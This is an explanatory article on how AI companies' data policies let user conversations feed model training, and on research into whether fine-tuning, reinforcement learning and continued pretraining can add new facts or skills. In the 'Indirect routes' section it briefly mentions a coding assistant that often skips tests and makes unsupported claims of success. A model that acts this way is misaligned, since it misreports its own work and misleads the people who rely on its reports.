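OpenAI turns training on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model*. Codex, its coding agent, has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which presumably means the files and tools around a task. The main ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change that setting, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

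Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to train generative models on saved chats and uploads when a setting called Keep Activity is on. Google also uses transcripts from Gemini Live, its voice mode, but uses the audio and video only if the user agrees.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it train on consumer chats? | If the user allows it | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
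| How long does it keep them? | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default, or up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
| What does switching training off cover? | Past and future chats, but not runs already in progress | New chats only | Future chats |
| What comes with a rating? | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years | The whole conversation | Up to 24 hours of chats if Keep Activity is off, for up to 3 years |
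| May it train on business and API use? | No | Only if the organisation opts in | Not for the paid API, but yes for the unpaid one |

Ratings are a significant exception to training opt-outs. A person who has opted out of training at OpenAI or turned off Keep Activity at Google can still click thumbs-down, and the company may then train on the accompanying conversation. Anthropic also reserves the right to train on feedback and lists no exception for people who opted out. Some conversations that the companies couldn't otherwise use can therefore reach the fast loop, though people who rate responses may not be typical users.

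The business exclusion removes much of the most useful material. Anthropic's exclusion covers its work, government and education products and API use, including through Amazon and Google. An engineer who runs Claude Code on a personal Max plan can contribute a debugging session to a future model, but a colleague doing the same work through the company's API account can't. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* is more permissive about unpaid API use, allowing human reviewers to read and annotate prompts and responses, but Google doesn't use paid traffic to improve its products.

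None of these permissions distinguishes pretraining from post-training. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves through "further training" on conversations, which could mean either continued pretraining or post-training. Users who consent generally can't tell which loop their chats will enter.

### How long a chat has to last

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company de-identifies the chats it keeps in its training pipelines under the five-year limit. Its 2025 announcement says only that longer retention will "better support model development and safety improvements". heise online explains the longer retention more specifically, reporting that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago and that consistent data over that time should make their behaviour more stable and predictable.

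Five years covers two or three such cycles, each taking 18 to 24 months from the start of development to release. But a chat may reach a model in much less time, because developers can add text late in the process, as the short gap between GPT-5.5's cutoff and its release suggests.

Consistency is a better reason for keeping chats. A team that compares candidate data mixes over many months needs the same chats each time. If some have expired, a difference between two trial models might come from the missing data rather than the change the team wanted to test.

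Anthropic's announcement gives a retention period of 30 days for people who decline training. Even if a quick refresh could finish in that time, the company may not use those chats in either loop, apart from ratings and conversations it flags for safety review. Its current help page describes the 30 days as the time it takes to remove a chat from back-end storage after the user deletes it, so a chat that nobody deletes can presumably last longer.

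Users' later choices affect the slow loop more than the fast one. If an Anthropic user deletes a chat or switches training off, the company leaves the affected chats out of future training runs. A post-training update that starts next month will have nearly all of this month's permitted chats, but a base model trained in two years will lack any that users have withdrawn by then.

OpenAI's users can withdraw less of their data. Opting out covers only new conversations, and according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule doesn't apply to chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. At Google, deleting a chat doesn't delete the copy that a reviewer has read.

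A company may also keep data that it isn't allowed to train on. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that everything people send to and receive from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, including on platforms where business customers previously had no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the purpose. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company said it wouldn't train on this data, and in November it began letting customers store the data on their own cloud services. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data in its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said the order didn't change which chats it could train on.

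### Indirect routes

A later model can also learn from a conversation without being trained on the transcript. A developer's staff might notice that the coding assistant often skips the tests, and write new practice problems or a grader that penalises unsupported claims of success. The reinforcement learning run would use only material the staff wrote, but users would still have caused the change in the weights.

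OpenAI says it uses API data from organisations that opt in to sharing it to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and "inform future evaluation and training of models". It also allows authorised staff and contractors to read consumer content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. Anthropic collects data from people who volunteer for studies, surveys and interviews, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

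Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. These corrections may contain knowledge that neither the user nor the model had. Google also says that users' Gemini settings don't control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, so chats can still contribute to those improvements after a user turns off training.

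This approach can work even for customers whose data is off limits. If a bank's engineers tell their account manager that the assistant keeps breaking database migrations, the developer can build practice tasks about migrations without seeing any of the bank's code. However, somebody has to notice the problem and think it's worth fixing. Staff are likely to hear about common or expensive failures but may never learn about one that affects forty users of an obscure library.

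The other indirect route is the public web. People publish code, articles and documentation that a model helped them write, and later crawls collect some of it. Anthropic says its crawler stays out of password-protected pages and obeys websites' instructions not to crawl. That keeps it away from private chats, but it can still collect what people publish afterwards. For example, a company could use Anthropic's API to write a library, under terms that forbid training on the conversation, and then post the code in a public repository where crawlers can reach it.

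A model developer can learn less from published code than from the session that produced it. The code usually comes without the prompt and the failed attempts, and often nothing marks which parts a model wrote. But people tend to publish work they think is good enough, so there is some selection for quality. Rival developers can crawl the same pages, so the company whose model did the work isn't the only one that can learn from it.

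### How much text users write

Popular assistants handle so many messages that user text might seem like a huge new source of training data. A rough estimate needs only two assumptions. Suppose a very popular consumer assistant receives 2.5 billion messages a day, and users write an average of 50 tokens in each, or a few short sentences. Over a year that comes to

$$2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{messages} \times 50\ \text{tokens} \times 365 \approx 4.6\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}.$$

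This is 46 trillion tokens, about three times the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3 and nearly eight times the main Olmo 3 mix. The result is proportional to both assumptions, so it falls to 23 trillion if users write only 25 tokens at a time.

The developer can't use all of this text. If the terms permit training on half of it, and a tenth of that half survives the removal of duplicates, personal details and very short messages, 2.3 trillion tokens remain, equal to 15% of the size of DeepSeek's corpus. The half and the tenth are guesses, but they illustrate how these limits could reduce an enormous amount of text to a moderate supplement.

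If an average response is 300 tokens long, the same assistant produces about 274 trillion tokens a year, six times as many as its users write.

API traffic is larger still. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. OpenAI's API was therefore processing roughly 20 trillion tokens a day, more than the whole DeepSeek-V3 corpus, and OpenAI may not train on any of that traffic by default.

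Traffic totals also include the same text many times, because an agent typically sends the model its whole history at every step. Suppose a session lasts 249 turns, as the median software engineering attempt did in the Microsoft AI chart, and each turn adds 400 tokens. The finished transcript has about 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed more than 12 million.

### How much of it is new

The model's own responses add surprisingly little by themselves. Suppose a developer takes the responses $y$ that a model $\pi_\theta$ wrote to a prompt $x$, and trains the same model to predict them. On average, the first update does nothing:

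$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The expression in brackets is the change in the weights that would make one response more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, making one more likely makes the others less likely, and over many samples these changes cancel out. They no longer cancel if the developer keeps only the responses that users accepted, or gives them more weight. The model then learns from the selection, and even a thumbs-up carries at most one bit of information.

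If the developer trains a different model on the old responses, the update no longer averages to zero. This is distillation, and it makes the new model more like the old one, mistakes included. It may help preserve a tone that users liked, but it doesn't supply facts that the old model lacked.

User messages can contain new information, but much less than their volume suggests. If 100,000 programmers paste in the same 200-token error message after a library renames a function, the logs grow by 20 million tokens but contain only one new fact. Many messages also contain questions rather than answers, because users ask about things they don't know, and some contain confident mistakes.

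The loss also doesn't distinguish text that is useful to learn from text that isn't. A random password is almost impossible to predict, so it contributes a lot to log-perplexity, but no developer wants the model to learn it. Order numbers, names and typing errors have the same problem to a lesser degree.

The best argument for training on user text is that it includes things people rarely publish and a web crawl would mostly miss, such as how an experienced accountant sorts out messy books or why an engineer rejected a plausible design. But this material often comes from business accounts, whose terms usually forbid training, or is mixed with private details. Anthropic filters or obfuscates sensitive data, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. These measures protect users but may also remove some of the context that made the examples informative.

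Corrections and outcomes are probably more useful per token than ordinary requests. In the programmer's session, the error message shows that the first script failed, and the next response contains a repair. A developer might learn more from a million such sessions, with reliable evidence of what worked, than from a billion requests for birthday poems.

### How soon reactions go stale

A user reacts to a particular response from a particular version of the model. Reactions are most useful for training while they are on-policy, because they address mistakes the model still makes, so developers have a limited time to collect them.

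Vercel's AI Gateway connects developers' applications to models from many suppliers. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026), Vercel found in November 2026 that use of a typical model among its customers peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. If use falls exponentially after the peak, half of all use after the peak comes in the first six weeks and three quarters in the first twelve.

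Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that, within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams that had used it had switched to another. Of the teams that switched, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten moved to a different lab. When a team changes labs, the original developer loses that team's feedback.

The six-week figure probably exaggerates the turnover in the wider market. Clubic points out that Vercel's customers aren't representative, and that they use the gateway partly because it makes switching easy. Some teams also keep using older models. According to TechRadar, 20% of teams still use Claude Haiku 4.5, just behind the 22% that use the newer Haiku 5.5.

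Vercel measures API traffic, which developers mostly can't train on. In a consumer app, the company chooses the default model and can move nearly everyone to a new version at once, so the time available for on-policy feedback depends mainly on how often it releases updates. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1.

A developer can try to correct for reactions to an older version by reweighting them. If the old version wrote a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, the standard correction multiplies its influence on the update by

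$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before token $i$. Small differences multiply over a long response. If the new version gives each of 500 tokens 2% more probability than the old one did, the weight is about 20,000. If it gives each token 2% less, the weight is about 0.00004. A few old responses would then dominate the update while most counted for almost nothing, so developers usually cap the weights or collect fresh responses.

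The prompts stay useful much longer. A developer can give a two-year-old request to the current model and grade the new response, if the task still makes sense and there is a way to check the result. A broken script with a good set of tests can still be a useful training problem years later, whereas a stored complaint that answers are too long may be misleading once a refresh has shortened them.

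## Can a model learn new facts without a new pretraining run?

Many people think models get their facts from pretraining and that post-training only changes how they answer. On that view, a coding assistant can't learn a function's new name until its developer trains a new base model.

A model can learn new facts without a new pretraining run. Fine-tuning can add facts to its weights, and continued pretraining can add several months' worth at once. But fine-tuning on new facts tends to damage the model's knowledge of old ones, and models learn facts very slowly from pass-or-fail rewards. Whether the facts come through a new base model or a post-training update, a model usually has to see each one in several wordings before it can use it.

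### Why one wording isn't enough

A model can recite a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people, which let them control everything the model read about each person. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates.

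They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had therefore read about the people in the test and practised the question format, but had never seen a question about those people.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
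|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model predicted the facts in the text almost perfectly, so it had stored them. To find out where, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. Accuracy for the employer was only 2% until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had linked the employer to everything earlier in the text, roughly as "someone born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only a name. Accuracy was higher for birth dates than for the other facts, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name.

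When the model was trained on five shuffled and reworded versions, the classifiers could identify all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared. Only the name reliably came before every fact, so the model associated the facts with it.

Repeating the same wording more times didn't help. A model five times larger still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies. So if 100,000 programmers paste in the same error message, their logs are a poor way to teach a model the new name.

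Two further results make the problem look less serious for real models. When the training data included many varied biographies of some people, as the web does for celebrities, the model also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography each. A commercial base model was trained on varied text about millions of subjects, and often on question-and-answer data too, so it may store a fact from a single mention better than these small models did.

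### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

In a refresh, the model gets new facts mostly from example responses. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those examples contain facts the model lacks. They took questions built from Wikidata, a public database, and first checked which answers Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew.

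For this check, they asked the model each question ten times, each time with a different set of worked examples in the prompt. Each time, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right every time. The rest fell into two intermediate classes. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown.

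They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all. The paper plots the difference in speed but gives no single ratio.

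Learning the unknown facts made the model worse at recalling other facts. A linear fit describes the effect on test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

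The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts that the base model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training, as it began to hallucinate, or give false answers.

Gekhman and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know". With the last method, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it trained, but it answered fewer than 60% of all the questions. All three methods protect old facts by teaching the model few or none of the new ones.

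### What later experiments changed

That study tested one model, which is now old. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It found the same damage and a way to avoid most of it.

Their method, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as a teacher. They trained the model for one pass on known facts so that it learned the question format, saved a copy, and then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

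$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term is ordinary next-token loss. The second grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the saved copy's, much like the drift penalty in preference training. The table gives results for the smallest model, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in the training set.

| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts outside the training set still answered correctly |
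|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | | 96% |

A refresh can add thousands of facts with only a modest loss of old ones, so the trade-off in the 2024 study isn't inevitable. The third row of the table is useful when a developer instead wants to change the format of answers without changing the model's knowledge. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, could learn the format but hardly any new facts.

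For new facts, however, Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on the same questions it had trained on. The 95% shows that the model memorised the answers, but not that it could give them in reply to a different question or use them while doing something else. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are a good reason to doubt that it could.

The two fine-tuning studies also explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to guess, because the damage spread to types of question that weren't in the training set. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries up to a million made-up places belong to. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points. The model should have learned to guess in both cases, so the main cause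 seems to be interference, in which new facts disturb old facts about things with similar names.

The habit explanation may still be right about a different failure, in which models invent details about subjects they never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset into separate claims and tested the base model on each. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. They then had another model rewrite the responses without those claims, and fine-tuned on the result.

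On a test that asks for biographies of 500 people, the share of claims that were correct rose from 36% to 56%. The model also refused 252 requests, up from 4, and the total number of correct claims fell by half. It mostly refused requests about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. Fine-tuning evidently teaches a model when to attempt an answer, and training on examples full of unfamiliar facts makes it attempt too many answers. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that retrieval or continued pretraining is a better way to supply new facts, but they don't test this themselves.

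### How many bits a reward carries

Reinforcement learning gives a model even less to learn a fact from. A pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The information from a pass-or-fail attempt reaches one bit when the model passes half the time. If it passes 1% of the time, each attempt yields only 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that reinforcement learning is inefficient because each attempt takes a lot of compute and, for most of training, yields very little information.

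A document supplies a training signal at every token. OpenAI's newest base models score a log-perplexity of about 0.8 on the company's own code, which corresponds to $0.8/\ln 2 \approx 1.15$ bits per token. At that rate, a 100,000-token document contains about 115,000 bits that the model failed to predict. An agent session of the same length, with one pass-or-fail reward at the end, provides at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses about 3 bits per token for pretraining, which would widen the gap. It calls that figure plausible given GPT-4's estimated size and training data.

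*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, used this argument to predict an experimental result. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, even a tiny add-on should be able to hold all of it. In experiments on mathematics problems, training an add-on of 3 million parameters on a model of 8 billion worked as well as training all the model's weights.

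That run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, on 5.3 million attempts, so by the same count its rewards carried at most about 0.7 megabytes.

Suppose the renamed function's new name could be any of 1,024 equally plausible ones. A single line in the library's changelog states the name, which provides $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information. A model that has to guess the name and run the code to check it will need 1,024 attempts on average to succeed once. If the training method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, all 16 fail about 98% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them because no attempt was better than average.

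Even this example overstates how well reinforcement learning works, because a model that gives the new name almost no probability may never try it. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a similar task, in which models had to memorise a random number either from the answer itself or from feedback on their guesses. The results matched the predicted gap, though a task this simple was almost certain to show it.

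The bound distinguishes reinforcement learning from next-token training, so it doesn't separate all post-training from pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning also gives a signal at every token of the response, so the trouble that Gekhman and colleagues found must have another cause. The large number for documents is also an upper limit. Most of those bits describe word choice and other details that nobody needs the model to remember, and Allen-Zhu and Li's model predicted the facts in its biographies almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about them.

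A developer can also raise the limit on how much information reinforcement learning gets from each attempt. *sft v rl* (2025), another blog post, notes that rewarding individual tokens would let the information grow with the length of the attempt. It also calculates that comparing a group of attempts can yield more than one bit per attempt.

An attempt at a task can contain information that the reward doesn't. If the model calls a function by its old name and the error message gives the new one, it can copy the new name into its next try and pass. Training then reinforces a response that contains the right name. But the model may learn from this to read error messages carefully rather than to recall the name without one.

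The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works very well in practice even though it seems to convey so little information. One bit can be useful for choosing between two strategies the model already knows, but it is much less useful for learning a name the model has never seen.

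### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining can teach a model new facts in bulk, in the many wordings people naturally use. The difficulty is keeping the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

Much of this depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers typically raise it quickly at the start of pretraining and then lower it along a cosine curve,

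$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}\right)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ counts training steps after the initial rise and $T$ is the length of the decline. By the end the rate is often a tenth of its maximum. A developer who simply carries on at that rate will find that the model adapts poorly to new text. Raising the rate again helps it learn, but it also overwrites more of what it knew.

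Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, raised the learning rate, lowered it again along the same kind of curve as in the original training, and mixed some of the original data into the new data, which is called replay. When the old and new data were both English web text, 5% replay was enough. When the new data was German, they used 25%. On average, the updated models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on all the data, at a fraction of the compute. The English result held for a model with 10 billion parameters, but they tested the German update only on a model with 405 million.

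Those experiments involved one big update. A developer who wants to keep a model current has to update it repeatedly, and small losses could add up. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated eleven years of repeated updates using 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the first month's crawl, then updated them on each later crawl in turn.

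In one version, each monthly update had a budget of about 2.9 billion tokens. If half of those were replayed from earlier months, the hundredth update would use 1.46 billion tokens from the new month and about 15 million from each earlier month. A model updated with a constant share of replay and a peak learning rate that fell over the years nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute. Giving every month an equal share worked badly because by the hundredth month only 1% of the update was new data.

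Li and colleagues' results on software are the most relevant to the renamed function. Replay helped with general web text, mathematics and NumPy, a mature library for numerical computing. It made the models worse at predicting answers on the programming site Stack Overflow and text about PyTorch, a machine-learning library that changes quickly. Old pages about a fast-changing library contain a lot of outdated code, so replaying them probably teaches the models the old names again.

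Both studies mostly measured text prediction and general benchmark scores, so they don't establish how many individual new facts a model could use afterwards. They do show that a developer can update a base model many times without starting again. Companies work at a much larger scale than the researchers did. DeepSeek used 839 billion extra tokens for V3.1, less than 6% of what it had used to train the original V3 base.

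### Rewriting a small corpus

A web crawl may contain thousands of pages about a popular library but only a single page of documentation for a new or obscure one. Continued pretraining on that page alone gives the model too few wordings of each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a small model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, and other researchers have since tried something similar with continued pretraining.

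Yang and colleagues, in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), started with a collection of articles and books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, picks out the people, places and ideas in each text and has a language model write about how they relate. Using GPT-4, they generated 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the original collection. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the generated text, then tested it on questions about the original texts without giving it access to them.

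Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The continued rise is encouraging, but each further gain of the same size takes about twice as much additional text as the last. Going from 1.3 million to 455 million tokens takes more than eight doublings.

Plain paraphrasing did much worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same line of work, reports that the value of repeated rephrasing fell off quickly. Reworded biographies succeeded on a different kind of test, in which each question asks for one fact about one person. Questions about a long article often require the reader to connect several things, and paraphrasing a passage adds no new connections.

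*Continually self-improving AI* also found that training on all 455 million tokens gave the model 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the source texts available when it answered. Rewriting a small corpus therefore works surprisingly well, but in this test it was less accurate than giving the model the original text.

### GPT-4o's new cutoff

OpenAI has updated the facts in a deployed model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 29 January 2025 state that the company extended GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 (OpenAI elsewhere gives October 2023) to June 2024. OpenAI said the update would make answers more current, especially about cultural and social trends and recent research.

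The notes don't specify what kind of training OpenAI used. Continued pretraining is most likely, since seven months of general knowledge is a lot to put into fine-tuning examples. The curves of accuracy by date also support this explanation. A new base under the old name would be surprising, but the notes don't rule it out. GPT-4o's effective cutoff may have moved by less than seven months.

Even with this method, the newest facts in the update were already seven months old when users got it. Such updates also seem less common than changes to behaviour. The release notes list several other updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and May 2025 that changed its writing, personality and problem-solving, but none of those entries mentions a later cutoff.

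### Training or looking it up

For the renamed function, varied training material would work best. The developer could collect the changelog, migration guides and public code that uses the new name, then have a model write more: old scripts with their corrected versions, questions about the error message, and small programs that use the function for different purposes. If the developer fine-tuned on this material, it should penalize drift from the earlier model, since the new name will probably resemble other function names that the assistant needs to tell apart.

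A rename is harder to learn than the facts in most of these experiments, because it replaces something the model already knows. The old name appears in years of public code, and replay will bring some of that code back into training. Programmers who haven't upgraded the library also still need the old name, so the assistant has to learn which name goes with which version.

Looking it up avoids most of this. The assistant can check which version is installed and read the matching documentation on the day the library changes. At GPT-5.6 Sol's input price of $4 per million tokens, reading a 2,000-token page costs 0.8 cents. A million lookups would cost $8,000, far less than a training run to teach the model one function. Retrieval is also the better choice for private facts, facts that change every week, and anything the developer may later need to delete.

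Training makes more sense than lookup for facts that many tasks depend on. A program may call hundreds of functions, and an assistant that looked up every one would be slow and expensive. The model also needs some knowledge to search well. For example, it won't look for a library's documentation if it has no information that the library exists. OpenAI said one reason for updating GPT-4o was that more recent training data helps the model frame its web searches.

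Retrieval works worst when the model is confident in outdated information, because it will write the old name without checking, even when a single search would find the right page. A refresh could address this without teaching the new name, by training the assistant to check the installed version whenever it uses a library that changes often.

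## Can post-training create new skills, or only bring out what the base can do?

An assistant that writes an outdated function name can usually check the installed version if someone tells it to. Training it to check unprompted uses an ability it already has. It is much less clear whether a post-training update can teach a model something its base couldn't do at all. If updates can't do this, feedback from deployment can only improve each base up to some limit, and users have to wait for a new base to get past it.

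### Elicitation and discovery

One view is that post-training only brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The 2023 LIMA paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people. The paper predates reasoning models and concerned fine-tuning on example responses rather than reinforcement learning.

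Pachocki defended a newer version of this view in OpenAI's November 2026 post on perplexity. He distinguishes creating a model, when its abilities emerge, from the "targeted elicitation" of those abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He says GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), and that OpenAI noticed this and built its reasoning models by drawing the ability out.

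In 2025, Jakub Pachocki had been less sure about the boundary between pretraining and post-training. He told Nature that reasoning models are rooted in what they learned in pretraining, but questioned whether the two stages should count as separate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*.

The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked. The strongest precedent comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which kept discovering new Go strategies by playing games and learning from the results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses similar trial and error.

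Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go player does, so random exploration would almost never earn a reward. Training works because the base model already produces sensible attempts. But those attempts stay close to what the base model would write anyway, and most outputs that depart from it are nonsense and get no reward.

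Both sides accept that reinforcement learning raises a model's average score. They disagree about what the base could have done with more chances.

### Success in many attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $M$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

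Suppose a developer tests a coding model on ten bugs. The base model fixes each bug 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model fixes six of the bugs 90% of the time each and never fixes the other four.

| Attempts per bug | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt. From 18 attempts onward, the base is ahead because it has a small chance of fixing every bug, while the trained model has no chance on four of them. The last row suggests that training made the model reliable on some bugs the base could already sometimes fix, and unable to fix others. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude instead that training had taught the model to fix bugs.

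Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers draw $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of 20 attempts was correct, half of all sets of ten include it, so the estimate for pass@10 is 50%.

### Where the base catches up

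Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Their tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models usually scored higher when $k$ was small, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

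They also tested the 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems, using both those problems and 821 similar ones it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
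| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt accuracy on the new problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5 points. Most of that drop came after step 150, when the model was still improving quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones. The drop seems to come partly from repeating a small set of problems too many times, which a developer with more varied tasks could avoid.

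The early loss was small and didn't always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 2.1 points below the base to 0.6 points above it. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base.

On 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

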